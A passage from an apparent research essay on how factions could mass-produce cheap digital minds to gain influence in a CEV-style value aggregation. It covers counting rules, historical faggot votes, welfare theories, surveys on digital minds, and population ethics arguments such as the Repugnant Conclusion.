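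This protection would weaken if factions competed repeatedly and each round's weight determined the next round's budget. If two factions started at equal size and the thriftier one gained 25% on its rival each round, it would be about nine times its rival's size after ten rounds. CEV is supposed to start only once, but its first output could set the rules for what follows, so it's unclear how much this compounding would apply.

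### What if the minds also work?

Some of these minds could earn money, and then both arguments apply. Suppose a lawyer's hardware costs $1,000 a year, and that over ten years the copy also adds weight worth $4,000 to its faction, or $400 a year. The faction breaks even if the copy earns just $600. Competition between factions would push the wage down to

wage = running cost − value of the weight.

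This leaves out training and the extra payoff in Hanson's wage formula, which would be added as before. Weight acts like a government subsidy for each worker hired.

The sponsored copy may not notice the lower wage, because its faction pays the missing $400. It keeps running and is no poorer than it would be at an unsubsidized subsistence wage. Clients pay less for legal advice, but lawyers without a sponsor are worse off, because neither a human nor an independent emulation that pays its own hardware bill can live on $600.

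If the weight each copy added were worth more than $1,000 a year to the faction, it would make copies even if nobody hired them. Wages for work they could do might fall to nearly nothing, and the copies nobody hired would be idle. The copying probably couldn't go on indefinitely, because each extra mind adds less weight than the one before, as with Dr. Evil's copies.

Paid work can also subsidize weight. If a copied worker already earns enough to cover its hardware, its weight on the target costs nothing extra. A law firm with 10,000 copied lawyers would have the weight of 10,000 minds even if its owners had never thought about the target, so a faction short of money would have good reason to run a business of this kind.

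### What does a mind need in order to count?

Subsistence has meant the least a mind needs to be counted, which depends on the counting rule. Suppose copying a mind costs $1 and running it costs $1,000 a year, and a single faction has $1 trillion to spend against 8 billion incumbents. In the last row, spending another dollar per mind makes each mind's wishes ten times as strong as a human's.

| Counting rule | Cost per mind | Minds made | Faction's share |
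|---|---|---|---|
| Stored minds count | $1 | 1,000 billion | 99.2% |
| Minds must run for one day | $3.74 | 267 billion | 97.1% |
| Minds must run for ten years | $10,001 | 0.1 billion | 1.2% |
| Minds must run for one day, and stronger wishes count for more | $4.74 | 211 billion, each counting as ten | 99.6% |

**Stored minds count.** Dr. Evil hoped to exploit this rule with his archive in Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. T is zero, and subsistence requires only space on a disk. Calling such a mind poor would be odd, since it isn't living at all. Apart from any experience the faction gives it to make it distinct, its wellbeing depends entirely on whether somebody runs it later, which the faction doesn't need to do.

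**If only minds running on a set date count,** each mind has to live, but only briefly. The faction starts its minds shortly before the count and has no use for them afterward. It could save more by running them slowly. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice the hardware, at least up to speeds well above human. If the same holds for slowing down, a mind at a thousandth of normal speed needs about a thousandth of the processing power and experiences 86 seconds during the day. It would still need memory, though copies could share most of it, as they do in Dr. Evil's archive.

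This rule is probably harder to exploit than it looks in the table. All 267 billion minds would have to run on the same day, and the rent on that much hardware would surely rise. The number of minds might then depend more on how much hardware exists than on anyone's budget.

If the date of the count were secret, these minds would live longer. If the AI will count at a random moment in the next ten years, a mind that runs for only one of those years has a one in ten chance of being counted. Ten such minds cost as much to run as one mind that runs for the whole period, but ten times as much to copy. The faction therefore does better to run each mind for all ten years and give it nothing beyond the minimum.

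If a mind must run for years to count, or if its weight grows with the time it has run, the result is closest to Hanson's economy. Almost the whole cost is hardware, and the minds live for a long time on as little of it as possible. A faction with $10,001 to recover on each mind would also want the mind to earn something, so the mind would probably become a copied worker as well.

Such minds may at least be safe from the rapid replacement that Shulman and Bostrom fear for obsolete workers, since a replacement would have to start the qualifying period again. That protection depends on what counts as "the same mind". A faction might prefer to restore every mind from a saved copy each morning, so that none grew bored or changed its views, and still claim that it had run the same minds for ten years.

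**Strength of preference counts.** Letting strong wishes outweigh more numerous weak ones helps protect minorities, but it also lets factions gain influence by manufacturing strong preferences. In the table, spending an extra dollar per mind reduces the number of minds by about a fifth and multiplies the weight of each by ten. A faction would therefore be willing to spend more on each mind, but the money would go toward making it want things more strongly, which might not be good for it.

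The AI would have difficulty comparing the strength of two minds' wishes, as Shulman and Bostrom explain. In the standard theory, a preference is strong or weak only relative to the same mind's other preferences. Multiplying all the numbers that describe someone's preferences by a thousand doesn't change their choices, so the larger numbers aren't evidence that they want anything more than other people do.

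One solution is to give every mind equal influence overall. A mind then gains no influence by scaling up all its wishes, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that something as simple as a digital thermostat might count as much as a complex mind. A faction could then make the simplest minds that qualify, which brings back the incentive to cut costs in a more extreme form.

Even if every mind has equal influence, a faction can still gain by making its minds single-minded. Arbital notes that in Bostrom's parliament a delegate can use most of its limited influence on the decision it cares about most. A mind with a hundred interests has to divide its influence, while a mind that cares only about the faction's cause can use all of it on that cause. The faction's ideal recruit would therefore care about nothing else, including its own living conditions.

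The AI could instead look for signs of strong feeling, such as distress when a wish goes unfulfilled. People often judge one another's wishes this way. This version of the rule would be the most worrying, because a faction could gain weight by making minds that really are distressed.

### Votes made out of land

British politics offers a partial precedent. From 1430, a man needed a freehold worth 40 shillings (£2) a year to vote in an English county. A freehold was originally land that he owned outright or held for life, but the term came to include annuities, rents, mortgages on freehold property and church posts, according to the University of Warwick's notes on early eighteenth-century elections.

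Landowners could therefore gain votes by dividing their estates. An estate worth £200 a year carried one vote if one man held it, but 100 votes if the owner split it into £2 holdings in the names of 100 men. Holdings of £2.50 would have produced only 80 votes, the same ratio as between the thrifty and generous factions above. Contemporaries called votes created this way "faggot votes", after the men whom officers listed on a military roll just to make up the numbers. There was no secret ballot until 1872, so the landowner could check that his voters did as he expected.

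The earliest known cases date from the 1620s. The *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695*, which became law in April 1696, voided any transfer of property made "in order to multiply Voices" and allowed only one vote for each house. But in the eighteenth century, landowners still transferred freeholds just before an election and took them back straight afterwards, much as a faction might run its minds only on the day of the count.

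The Reform Act of 1832 kept the 40-shilling freehold as one of many qualifications to vote. History of Parliament's *How many people could vote in the UK* (2026) describes how the rules varied between constituencies and how some people could vote in several. Parliament banned the splitting of property to create votes in boroughs in 1867 and in counties in 1884, but voters already on the roll kept their votes for life. The practice became pointless in 1918, when men no longer needed property to vote.

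In these cases, people gave each voter just enough to qualify and found ways around a law against it. The cases are weaker evidence about poverty, because an English faggot voter existed before anyone gave him a holding and usually had another income, so a £2 freehold did him no harm.

Ireland is closer to the case of digital minds, because many voters there lived on the land that qualified them. Hansard records a House of Commons speech on 26 April 1825 that contrasted English freeholders with Irish leaseholders, saying that the Irish voter owned no land and lived a "miserable existence" as a labourer. In 1829 Parliament raised the voting threshold in Irish counties to £10, and the electorate fell from 216,000 to 37,000, which suggests that more than four-fifths of voters had held less than that.

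This shows that a voting qualification can be so low that a destitute person meets it. It is not good evidence that the voting rule made these voters poor, because the speaker was attacking the system and rural Ireland had plenty of other reasons for poverty.

### When would the argument fail?

The pressure to keep these minds at subsistence depends on whether the faction making them has a rival. A faction that has a trillion units of money and must outvote 8 billion incumbents, but has no rival, gets 99.2% of the weight if it is thrifty and 99.0% if it is generous. Generosity lowers its share by 0.2 points, compared with 5.6 points against a thrifty rival. Without a rival, even a little concern for its minds might be enough to make it generous.

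There may also be no contest. If the counting rule excludes new minds, nobody gains weight by making them. Even if the rule counts them, the first mind has to be worth its cost. In Tullock's model, eight billion incumbents have the same effect as a rival that has already spent 8 billion times c, so a faction spends nothing unless V is larger than that. If a mind costs $1,000, the target must be worth more than $8 trillion to the faction before it makes any. That is a lot for a private fortune, but perhaps not for a large state or for anyone who thinks the whole future is at stake.

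A faction might also have money that it can't turn into more minds, perhaps because it has reached a legal limit on their number or has rented all the hardware available before the count. It could then spend the rest on the minds' wellbeing without reducing its weight in the target, provided that this doesn't use the same scarce hardware. But it could just as well keep the money.

If every faction had to meet the same welfare floor, none would lose weight to a rival by meeting it.

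Finally, wellbeing might cost very little. Shulman and Bostrom expect virtual goods to be much cheaper than the housing and transport humans need, and a digital mind need not suffer from disease or bad weather. If comfort added 1% to the cost of a mind instead of 25%, a faction that cut comfort while an equal rival didn't would gain only a quarter of a percentage point. If the faction could design minds that were happy at no extra cost, it would gain nothing by making them miserable. But it would still save money by switching them off after the count, because each extra day of life costs r, however happy the mind is.

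## How well or badly would such minds live?

A faction that spends only the minimum on each mind limits the mind's resources, but this doesn't determine how the mind feels. The same processor could run a mind in bliss or a mind in agony for an hour at the same electricity cost. Resources and wellbeing are harder to separate in humans, because a human without food gets hungry. A digital mind gets hungry only if someone designed it to or copied it from a brain that does.

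How well such minds would live depends on how the faction designs them and on what makes a life good. Philosophers usually choose between hedonism, preference satisfaction and lists of objective goods.

### What makes a life go well?

According to hedonism, a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. A mind alone in an empty virtual room could have an excellent life if it enjoyed every moment. It wouldn't matter that the mind had no friends, as long as it didn't miss them.

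According to preference-satisfaction theories, a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Minds made to add weight to a faction's target want that target most, but they may not get it, since the faction made them because other people want something else. If two factions want incompatible futures, the minds on at least one side will not get what they want most. Many of them will also die before then, and philosophers disagree about whether events after your death can make your life better or worse.

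Digital minds could also have wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. A faction could probably add this wish without losing any weight in the shared target, since almost any target would leave fourteen stars in place and the mind wouldn't need to use its influence to protect them. But satisfying it seems a poor consolation for a mind whose main wish fails. Some philosophers also don't count unreasonable wishes toward well-being, such as an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could still do well by this standard, because virtual reality could satisfy more ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, though this would take more resources than satisfying the wish about stars.

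Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people regardless of how they feel about them. Typical lists include knowledge, moral virtue, friendship and achievement, and a faction would need very different amounts of resources to provide each. A copy inherits knowledge and virtue from its original, so a faction that copies a wise and decent person needs no extra resources to provide either. Achievement takes time. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account on which the best achievements come from elaborate plans with many sub-plans, which would take longer than a day to complete.

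Friendship is somewhere in between. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that its ingredients might be loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history. A copy would remember the history, but the friend it shared that history with might not be running.

A related view is that a being flourishes when it fulfils its purpose, which for a digital mind might be whatever its creator intended. A mind made to be counted would then flourish when the AI counted it, even if it was miserable. This looks more like a problem with that version of the theory than a reason to think the mind would live well.

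### Why might a cheap life be a good one?

Hanson expects copying to favour emulations who value their lives even when they earn very little. In his debate with Hughes, he agreed it was fair to say he expects average quality of life to be higher than before, both for emulations at subsistence and for unemployed humans.

Hanson says in his comments in *Superintelligence 18* that most humans who have ever lived were poor, but that a typical poor person did not live like a slave. Poor emulations, he says, would work long hours, but they would have no pain, hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them, and their surroundings would look luxurious to us. One reader replied that emulations who cared about their surroundings would lose out to others who thought only about their jobs. Hanson answered that luxury need not be distracting. A mind made to influence a shared value target has no job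 to be distracted from, so its surroundings would depend only on whether its faction would pay for luxury.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could enjoy life far more than humans do. Humans evolved to feel pleasure and pain because these feelings helped our ancestors reproduce, and our pleasure has limits. Food stops being delicious when we are full, and most good things become boring if they continue. A designer could build digital minds without these limits.

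Pleasure might also become more intense. A few moments in a fire can end all of an animal's remaining chances to reproduce, while no single meal or sexual encounter improves them by as much. Evolution would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, more speculatively, that an engineered mind could feel pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are unpleasant.

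The faction would have to pay for this research only once. Suppose it has $1 trillion and spends $10 billion on designing a happier mind. It could then afford 1% fewer minds, but every copy would benefit. As in the earlier contest between equal factions, a 1% difference in costs would barely reduce its share of the weight. Designing minds to be happier would therefore cost much less than buying comforts for each one separately.

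This works best for minds that engineers build from scratch. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human psyche might destroy the person's identity, and an emulation has a human psyche. If the AI counts an emulation because it continues a particular human, the emulation might no longer count if a faction makes it too blissful.

### Are poor humans unhappy?

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from people who live on very little money. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,966 interviews with members of Indigenous or local communities at 19 sites in 18 countries. These communities depended on farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and most of the people interviewed had an estimated income of less than $1,000 a year. Researchers visited them and asked how satisfied they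 were with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10.

Average satisfaction was 6.8. At four sites it was above 8, which is similar to the richest countries. The highest average was 8.6, among farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala, and the lowest was 5.1, among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe. Richer households were slightly more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals. Wealth and village together explained 35%.

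The comparison with rich countries is imperfect because the Gallup World Poll asks people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life for them, which tends to produce lower answers than asking how satisfied they are. In recent data from the same countries, the gap was about one point. Subtracting a point from 6.8 leaves 5.8, and no country with an income below $4,500 per head scored above 5.5 in Gallup's 2022 figures. The satisfaction question may also be the better measure. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) found in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* that it tracks other measures of a good life more closely.

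Other evidence is less positive. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people in extreme poverty do not share the romantic view of living on very little. According to *Life satisfaction and subjective well-being in urban slums of Gorakhpur, India*, researchers still understand little about life satisfaction under chronic deprivation, and the big international surveys mostly reach people who are better off.

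Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, asked 20,000 people in seven countries about an imaginary drug that would lengthen their lives but make them much poorer. In one version, they and their households would spend the rest of their lives in poverty. In another, their household income would halve. The answers implied that losing a year of life is about as bad as spending one to two years in poverty, with a central estimate of 1.33 years. On that estimate, a year in poverty is worth a quarter of an ordinary year.

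The survey can't show whether poor lives are even barely worth living, because its method assumes that a year in poverty is never worse than a year of being dead. Decerf and colleagues made that assumption because no government could base its policies on the idea that a poor person's death is an improvement. The survey measures only how much worse people think poor lives are than ordinary ones.

This is only weak evidence about minds made to influence a value target, partly because the people Galbraith and colleagues studied had little money but were not at subsistence in the sense used here. The paper cites an earlier study of 33 similar communities in which cash from wages and business averaged $505 per adult, while total income, including crops and forest products, averaged $1,852. These communities also had families, neighbours, some control over their work and a landscape they knew well,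 which may be why the village mattered more than household wealth. A faction cutting costs would remove most of these things from its minds' lives first.

Another reason is that humans all have roughly the same kind of brain. Galbraith and colleagues cite earlier research finding that most people are fairly happy by default. A careful copy of a human might inherit that tendency, but an engineered mind could have any default level of happiness.

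Even a digital mind's own opinion might not settle how well it lives. In *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, Marsh (2014) takes seriously the possibility that humans are poor judges of how well their lives are going. A faction could make this problem much worse by designing a mind that reports being satisfied whatever it feels.

### How could such a life go badly?

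The most obvious problem is that their lives might be extremely short. The following calculation is new but uses the invented figures from the earlier comparison of counting rules: $1 to copy a mind, $1,000 a year to run it at normal speed, and a budget of $1 trillion. It ignores the cost of memory, which doesn't fall when a mind runs more slowly.

| How each mind must run | Minds made | Experience per mind | Total experience |
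|---|---|---|---|
| Stored only | 1,000 billion | none | none |
| One day, at a thousandth of normal speed | 997 billion | 86 seconds | 2.7 million years |
| One day, at normal speed | 267 billion | 1 day | 730 million years |
| Ten years, at normal speed | 0.1 billion | 10 years | 1 billion years |

Together, 8 billion humans have about 22 million years of experience every day. The slowed minds would outnumber humanity by more than 100 to 1, but their whole lives would add up to only an eighth of that experience. If each mind's 86 seconds were painful, this would still be terrible, but the number of minds would be a poor measure of how terrible it was.

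The bottom two rows contain similar amounts of experience, but the one-day rule divides it into 267 billion lives that end almost immediately. This division doesn't matter to a strict hedonist, who only adds up pleasure and pain. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it does matter if death is bad in itself, or if dying young seriously deprives someone who could have lived for a long time. On either view, each of the 267 billion minds would have a complaint.

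Isolation is another danger. A faction needs every copy to keep supporting its cause until the AI has counted it, and copies that talk to each other may change their views, so the faction's safest policy would be to prevent all contact between them. Saving resources may not be the main motive, since billions of copies running on the same day could presumably keep one another company with little extra computation.

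Distress might also go unnoticed. When an emulated lawyer becomes desperate, her work suffers, which gives her employer a reason to find out why. A mind made only to influence the value target has no job, so its distress wouldn't show up in its work. The faction that made it would lose nothing by ignoring the distress, unless the distress changed what the mind wished for or stopped it from counting toward the target.

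Mass copying makes such neglect more dangerous. Suppose one design in a hundred has a hidden flaw that makes the mind miserable. If a faction used many different designs, about 1% of its minds would be miserable. If it used one design for all 267 billion, there would be a 99% chance that none was miserable and a 1% chance that they all were. But it would have to examine only one mind to find the flaw, so a check could be worthwhile even to a faction with very little concern for its minds, though it would be hard to know what to look for.

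The worst case is a counting rule that treats distress as a sign of strong preferences. Minds made to exploit this rule would live badly whether welfare consists in pleasure or in satisfied preferences. The faction that made them couldn't engineer them to feel pleasure without losing influence over the value target, because the rule would give contented minds less weight.

### Would selection favour suffering?

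According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom thinks the happiness of emulations that worked all the time would depend on how humans feel about work now, whether employers would select people who like it, and whether happiness helps people work harder. Emulations would also escape some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury.

Pain might persist in such an economy if it made workers more productive. A worker who dreads failure, for example, may check a contract more carefully. But motivating workers may not require pain. Shulman and Bostrom mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", where a setback makes them feel less wonderful instead of making them suffer. Whether workers motivated this way could compete with frightened ones is unknown.

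A mind made only to be counted doesn't have to do anything, so it doesn't need pain to motivate it. A faction would gain no weight by making its minds suffer, unless the rules reward intensity. This is probably the best reason to doubt that factions competing for weight would cause suffering on purpose.

But the same argument applies to happiness, which adds no weight either. The minds would feel whatever their design happened to make them feel. An emulation would feel what a human would feel on waking up alone in an empty place with nothing to do. Some people might find that peaceful for a day, but solitary confinement is a punishment, and ten years of it would be horrible. A faction could choose originals who tolerate solitude well, and would have a reason to if loneliness made copies break down or abandon the cause.

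Nobody knows how well minds built from scratch would live by default. Training might also affect their welfare, if engineers shape a mind with rewards and punishments that it feels. Copying would make training a small part of their total welfare, because a trillion copies could share the results of one painful training process, though each might remember it.

### What if nobody is there?

Bostrom worries that the minds that earn the most may not be conscious. He also suggests in *Superintelligence 18* that minds might outsource more and more of their thinking, and adds that evolution needn't preserve the good things it once produced.

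Minds made to influence the value target don't earn wages, but the faction that makes them would still remove everything they don't need in order to be counted. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, although people who are blind seem just as aware and matter just as much. A faction could save computing power by leaving out sight and then look for other parts to remove. If the counting rule tested for consciousness only by asking questions, the faction might end up with minds that gave the right answers but experienced nothing.

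According to hedonism, a digital mind without experience would have no welfare, so it couldn't live badly. But if preferences matter even without experience, it could still have a bad life. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked experts how likely it was that a computer system with no capacity for experience could have welfare, and the median answer was 10%.

Removing experience would protect minds from suffering only if the faction removed all of it. A mind with no senses, no company and just enough awareness to count might enjoy very little but still be able to feel afraid.

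### What happens after the count?

Once the AI has fixed its target, the faction could delete its minds, store them or keep them running. Storing minds takes far fewer resources than running them, so a faction with even slight concern for its minds would have little reason to delete them.

How bad deletion would be depends partly on whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original, which Shulman and Bostrom say may be unclear. Deleting a copy after a day ends a life if the copy is a new person, but loses only the memory of that day if it is another instance and the original survives. One reader in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggested merging an unwanted copy's memories into a similar copy instead, but didn't know whether this was feasible.

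Storage would allow somebody to compensate the minds later, and they wouldn't notice the wait. Giving all 267 billion minds from the one-day rule another 80 years each, at the same price of $1,000 a year, would cost about $21,000 trillion. That is more than 200 years of output for an economy producing $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of today's world economy. In an economy 10,000 times larger, it would be about 2% of a single year's output. If output doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's model, the economy would reach that size in about 20 years.

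The minds might get to live without anyone's charity. If they want to live, that wish is among those the AI combines, and a great many minds share it. An AI that takes their wishes seriously would have a reason to wake them up.

This gives the faction a reason to remove the wish. In the contest between two equal factions, each had 49.8% of the weight. If one faction's minds devoted a tenth of their influence to their own revival, only 44.8% would be left for its cause. That loss of 5 percentage points is about what the generous faction lost by spending 25% more on each mind. A faction focused on winning would therefore prefer minds that are content to be switched off.

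If only preferences matter, such minds would perhaps lose nothing when the faction deleted them. But a hedonist would say that they lose all the pleasure they could have had, whether or not they want it, and an objective-list theorist would say the same about friendships and achievements. The three theories agree much more about a mind in agony than about a contented mind that dies after a day.

The faction might also find the wish to live hard to remove. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could make new minds unified enough that an implanted preference wouldn't conflict with anything deeper. But emulations are copies of human minds, and most humans want to live. The extrapolation in CEV would make this harder still, because a mind that learned how its faction had made it so willing to die might no longer be willing.

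### What do forecasters expect?

Nobody seems to have forecast the welfare of minds made to influence a shared value target, but there are forecasts about digital minds in general. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including specialists in digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's.

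Fifty-two respondents rated the combined welfare they expected all digital minds to have ten years after the first, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median rating was 5 and the mean was 4.4. One in five respondents expected the total to be negative.

Optimists in the survey said that developers might design minds to be happy, and that happy minds could be more productive or easier to sell. Pessimists mentioned mistreatment, painful training and developers who cared only about usefulness. Most of the commercial reasons for optimism disappear when a mind has no customers and no work, but the mind could still be neglected. The survey's slight optimism therefore probably shouldn't carry over to minds made to influence a shared value target.

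The respondents also expected fast growth, with a median estimate that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Excluding people who answered "never", the mean was 89 years, so a minority expected much slower growth. Respondents answered both questions on the assumption that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

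In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) estimated the number of digital minds but not their welfare. He counted AI systems that show enough of five visible traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He left open whether such systems feel anything.

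His first method adds up possible uses, such as virtual friends and office workers. It gives a median of about 250 million digital minds in 2035, but the top of the 95% range is about 20 billion, 80 times the median. His second method starts from the supply of AI chips. If digital minds used 0.01% of the computing power in a moderate scenario, there would be about 530 million in 2035. If they used 0.1% in a more optimistic scenario, there would be about 14 billion.

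Shiller concludes that demand will probably limit the number of digital minds more than computing power will, because people need only a limited number of virtual friends. A faction competing for weight in the shared value target would have no such limit and might use all the computing power it could afford. His estimates also leave out minds that somebody creates but never really uses, such as military drones that nobody switches on, so they would leave out a faction's stored copies.

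## Is it wrong to create such minds if their lives are worth living?

A faction accused of mistreating its minds could reply that it has harmed nobody, because the minds wouldn't otherwise exist and are glad that they do. If all their lives are worth living, it is hard to see who would have grounds to complain.

### The non-identity problem

Philosophers have argued about a similar defence of parents since at least the 1980s. Derek Parfit gives the example of a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. If she waited several years, she could give a child a better start, but it would be a different child, conceived from a different egg. So waiting would not have been better for the child she has now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the puzzle to an idea that many people find obvious, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If the child's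 life is worth living and nobody else suffers, the girl's choice is bad for no one, yet it still seems that she should have waited.

Gregory Kavka's example is closer to what a faction does. For $50,000, a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and give it to a rich man at birth as his slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. Without the contract, the couple would have conceived at a different moment or not at all, so this particular child would almost certainly never have existed.

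David Boonin accepts that such choices aren't wrong. He thinks we condemn the couple because a low quality of life normally means that somebody has made the person worse off, and we forget that this case is different. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who understand the difference still condemn the couple.

The defence is weaker for digital minds. A human's identity depends on which sperm meets which egg, so almost any change in the parents' plans produces a different person, but a faction can run the same digital mind in an empty room or a pleasant one, for a day or for eighty years. In the earlier example, a thrifty faction made 1,000 billion minds, and a generous faction with the same budget made 800 billion. If the thrifty faction had been generous, 200 billion of its minds would never have existed, but the other 800 billion would have had better lives,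 so they can make the ordinary complaint that the faction left them worse off than it could have.

The faction might answer that it would have made no minds if it had been obliged to pay for comforts. Kavka's couple could likewise say they would have had no child without the contract. That may be true, but they could have had the same child and kept it, however unlikely they were to do so. David Heyd would still not call the faction's choice wrong, because he thinks people have no moral status in a decision about whether to create them. But his view applies only to the decision to create. Once a mind is running, the faction is dealing with somebody who exists, and the mind's origin does not excuse isolating or deleting it.

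### Can a faction wrong a mind without making it worse off?

James Woodward argues that an act can violate someone's rights even if it leaves them better off. In his example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still wronged him. Similarly, if everyone has a right not to be born a slave, Kavka's couple violated their child's right by creating him.

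Parfit doubted that a right matters much if its owner doesn't regret the violation. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient in an emergency has no permission, but we assume the patient would give it. Perhaps a mind that is glad to exist would similarly waive its right to a better start. J. David Velleman disagrees, arguing that a child who is glad to be born hasn't given up his birthright.

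The argument from rights also seems to condemn too many people. An enslaved couple who have a child know that he will be born a slave, but few of us would say that they wrong him. Hallie Liberto's account in terms of exploitation can explain why, since the enslaved couple, unlike Kavka's couple, do not profit from their child's slavery. On this account, a charity that could afford only a bare existence for its minds might do nothing wrong, but a faction that keeps its minds poor to gain influence over the shared value target would be exploiting them.

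Bonnie Steinbock proposes a decent minimum instead. A child's life should hold a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. A mind that runs alone for a day would probably fall short, even if it enjoyed the day.

### A trillion lives barely worth living

Parfit responded by giving up the idea that whatever is bad must be bad for someone. We could instead judge which population would be better, regardless of who is in it. The girl should then wait because the later child would have a better life.

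Two populations, invented for this report, illustrate what this implies for a faction. Welfare is on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it and 1 is an excellent human life. One population has a trillion minds with welfare of 0.01 each, and the other has 10 billion with 0.8 each.

| Way of judging | A trillion minds at 0.01 | 10 billion minds at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
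| Total welfare | 10 billion | 8 billion |
| Average welfare | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Total above a critical level of 0.05 | −40 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Total welfare if 1% of minds have −2 instead | −10.1 billion | 7.7 billion |

*Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill 2023) gives the formulas behind the first three rows. If N is the number of minds and Q is their average welfare, the total view ranks populations by N × Q and the average view by Q alone. A critical-level view uses N × (Q − α), where α is the welfare a life must exceed before adding it makes the world better.

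On the total view, the trillion poor minds are better. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, his formulation is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were "barely worth living".

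This conclusion is hard to avoid just by rejecting the total view. If we start with the 10 billion minds at 0.8 and add another 10 billion at 0.05, we harm nobody, and the new minds have lives worth living, so this doesn't seem to make things worse. If we then give all 20 billion the same welfare, 0.43, total welfare rises slightly and everyone is equal, which seems better. But if we keep repeating these two steps in the same proportions, after seven rounds in total there are 1.28 trillion minds with welfare of about 0.01.

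On the average view, even the first addition makes things worse. On the critical-level view, additions make things worse from the second round, when the added minds have welfare of only about 0.027. But both views also imply that creating a billion miserable minds can be better than creating a trillion whose lives are slightly good. Suppose there are 8 billion humans with welfare of 0.8. Adding the trillion minds at 0.01 would reduce the average to 0.016, while adding a billion minds at −2 would reduce it only to 0.49. With a critical level of 0.05, the trillion minds would lower the total by 40 billion, and the billion miserable ones would lower it by only about 2 billion. Philosophers call this implication the Sadistic Conclusion, and it seems worse to me than the result these views were meant to avoid.

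Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. According to Chappell and colleagues, these philosophers argue that people are bad at imagining very large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still good for the person who has it. Even if they are right, the total view gives a thrifty faction little support. The generous faction makes 800 billion minds instead of 1,000 billion, so it produces more total welfare if its extra spending raises the welfare of each life by more than a quarter. If each life starts at 0.01, raising it to 0.0126 is enough, and almost any comfort that works would do that.

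### What if 1% are miserable?

The only change in the last row of the table is that 10 billion of the trillion minds have welfare of −2, perhaps because of an unnoticed design flaw. They contribute −20 billion to total welfare. The other 990 billion contribute only 9.9 billion, so the total is about −10 billion, and it would have been better to create none of them. If the same share of the 10 billion well-off minds had welfare of −2, their total would fall by less than 4%.

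When lives are barely worth living, each miserable mind cancels out 200 of the others, so total welfare turns negative once about one mind in 200 is miserable. If the other minds had a welfare of 0.8, more than a quarter of the population would have to be miserable for that to happen. A faction that defends its minds' lives as just good enough therefore has to be very sure that almost none of them are miserable.

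On the total view, the faction could make up for the misery by adding slightly more than a trillion further minds at 0.01. The view implies that enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of agony, which philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Many people who could accept Parfit's original version may reject this one.

### Do happy lives count in favour of creating someone?

On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Some supporters add that we can't compare a person's welfare with never existing. The most serious problem is that these claims together imply that a faction that makes 10 billion minds in constant agony hasn't made the world worse, because none of those minds is worse off than if nobody had made it.

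Shulman and Bostrom reject strict person-affecting views for another reason. Climate policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it changes who will exist. On a strict view, we would then have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that this doesn't refute the separate claim that creating happy people is neutral. Someone could think it matters how good future lives are but see no reason to create extra lives.

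Asymmetric views keep part of that claim. On these views, it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. The trillion minds at 0.01 would add no value to the world. If 1% of them were miserable, they would make the world worse by 20 billion, and the faction could not count the other 990 billion minds in its favor.

Suppose 10 billion people have wonderful lives and one has a rare disease that makes life not worth living. The usual objection to giving good lives no weight is that only the bad life would then count, so it would be better if nobody existed. Chappell and colleagues discuss a more complicated version of the view, on which the populated world and the empty one are on a par, but they think this is still wrong because the populated world is clearly better.

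Critics also ask why misery should count against creating someone if happiness doesn't count in favour. One answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a child who would have been happy misses out only in a world where he never exists, while a miserable child suffers in a world where he does exist.

These theories have different implications for creating the trillion minds if every life is slightly good. If 1% are miserable, the total, critical-level and asymmetric views all imply that it would have been better not to create any of the trillion. The average view implies the same if the existing population is reasonably happy. So the faction's case may depend less on which population theory is right than on whether the faction can keep misery very rare.

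### Making a person for a purpose

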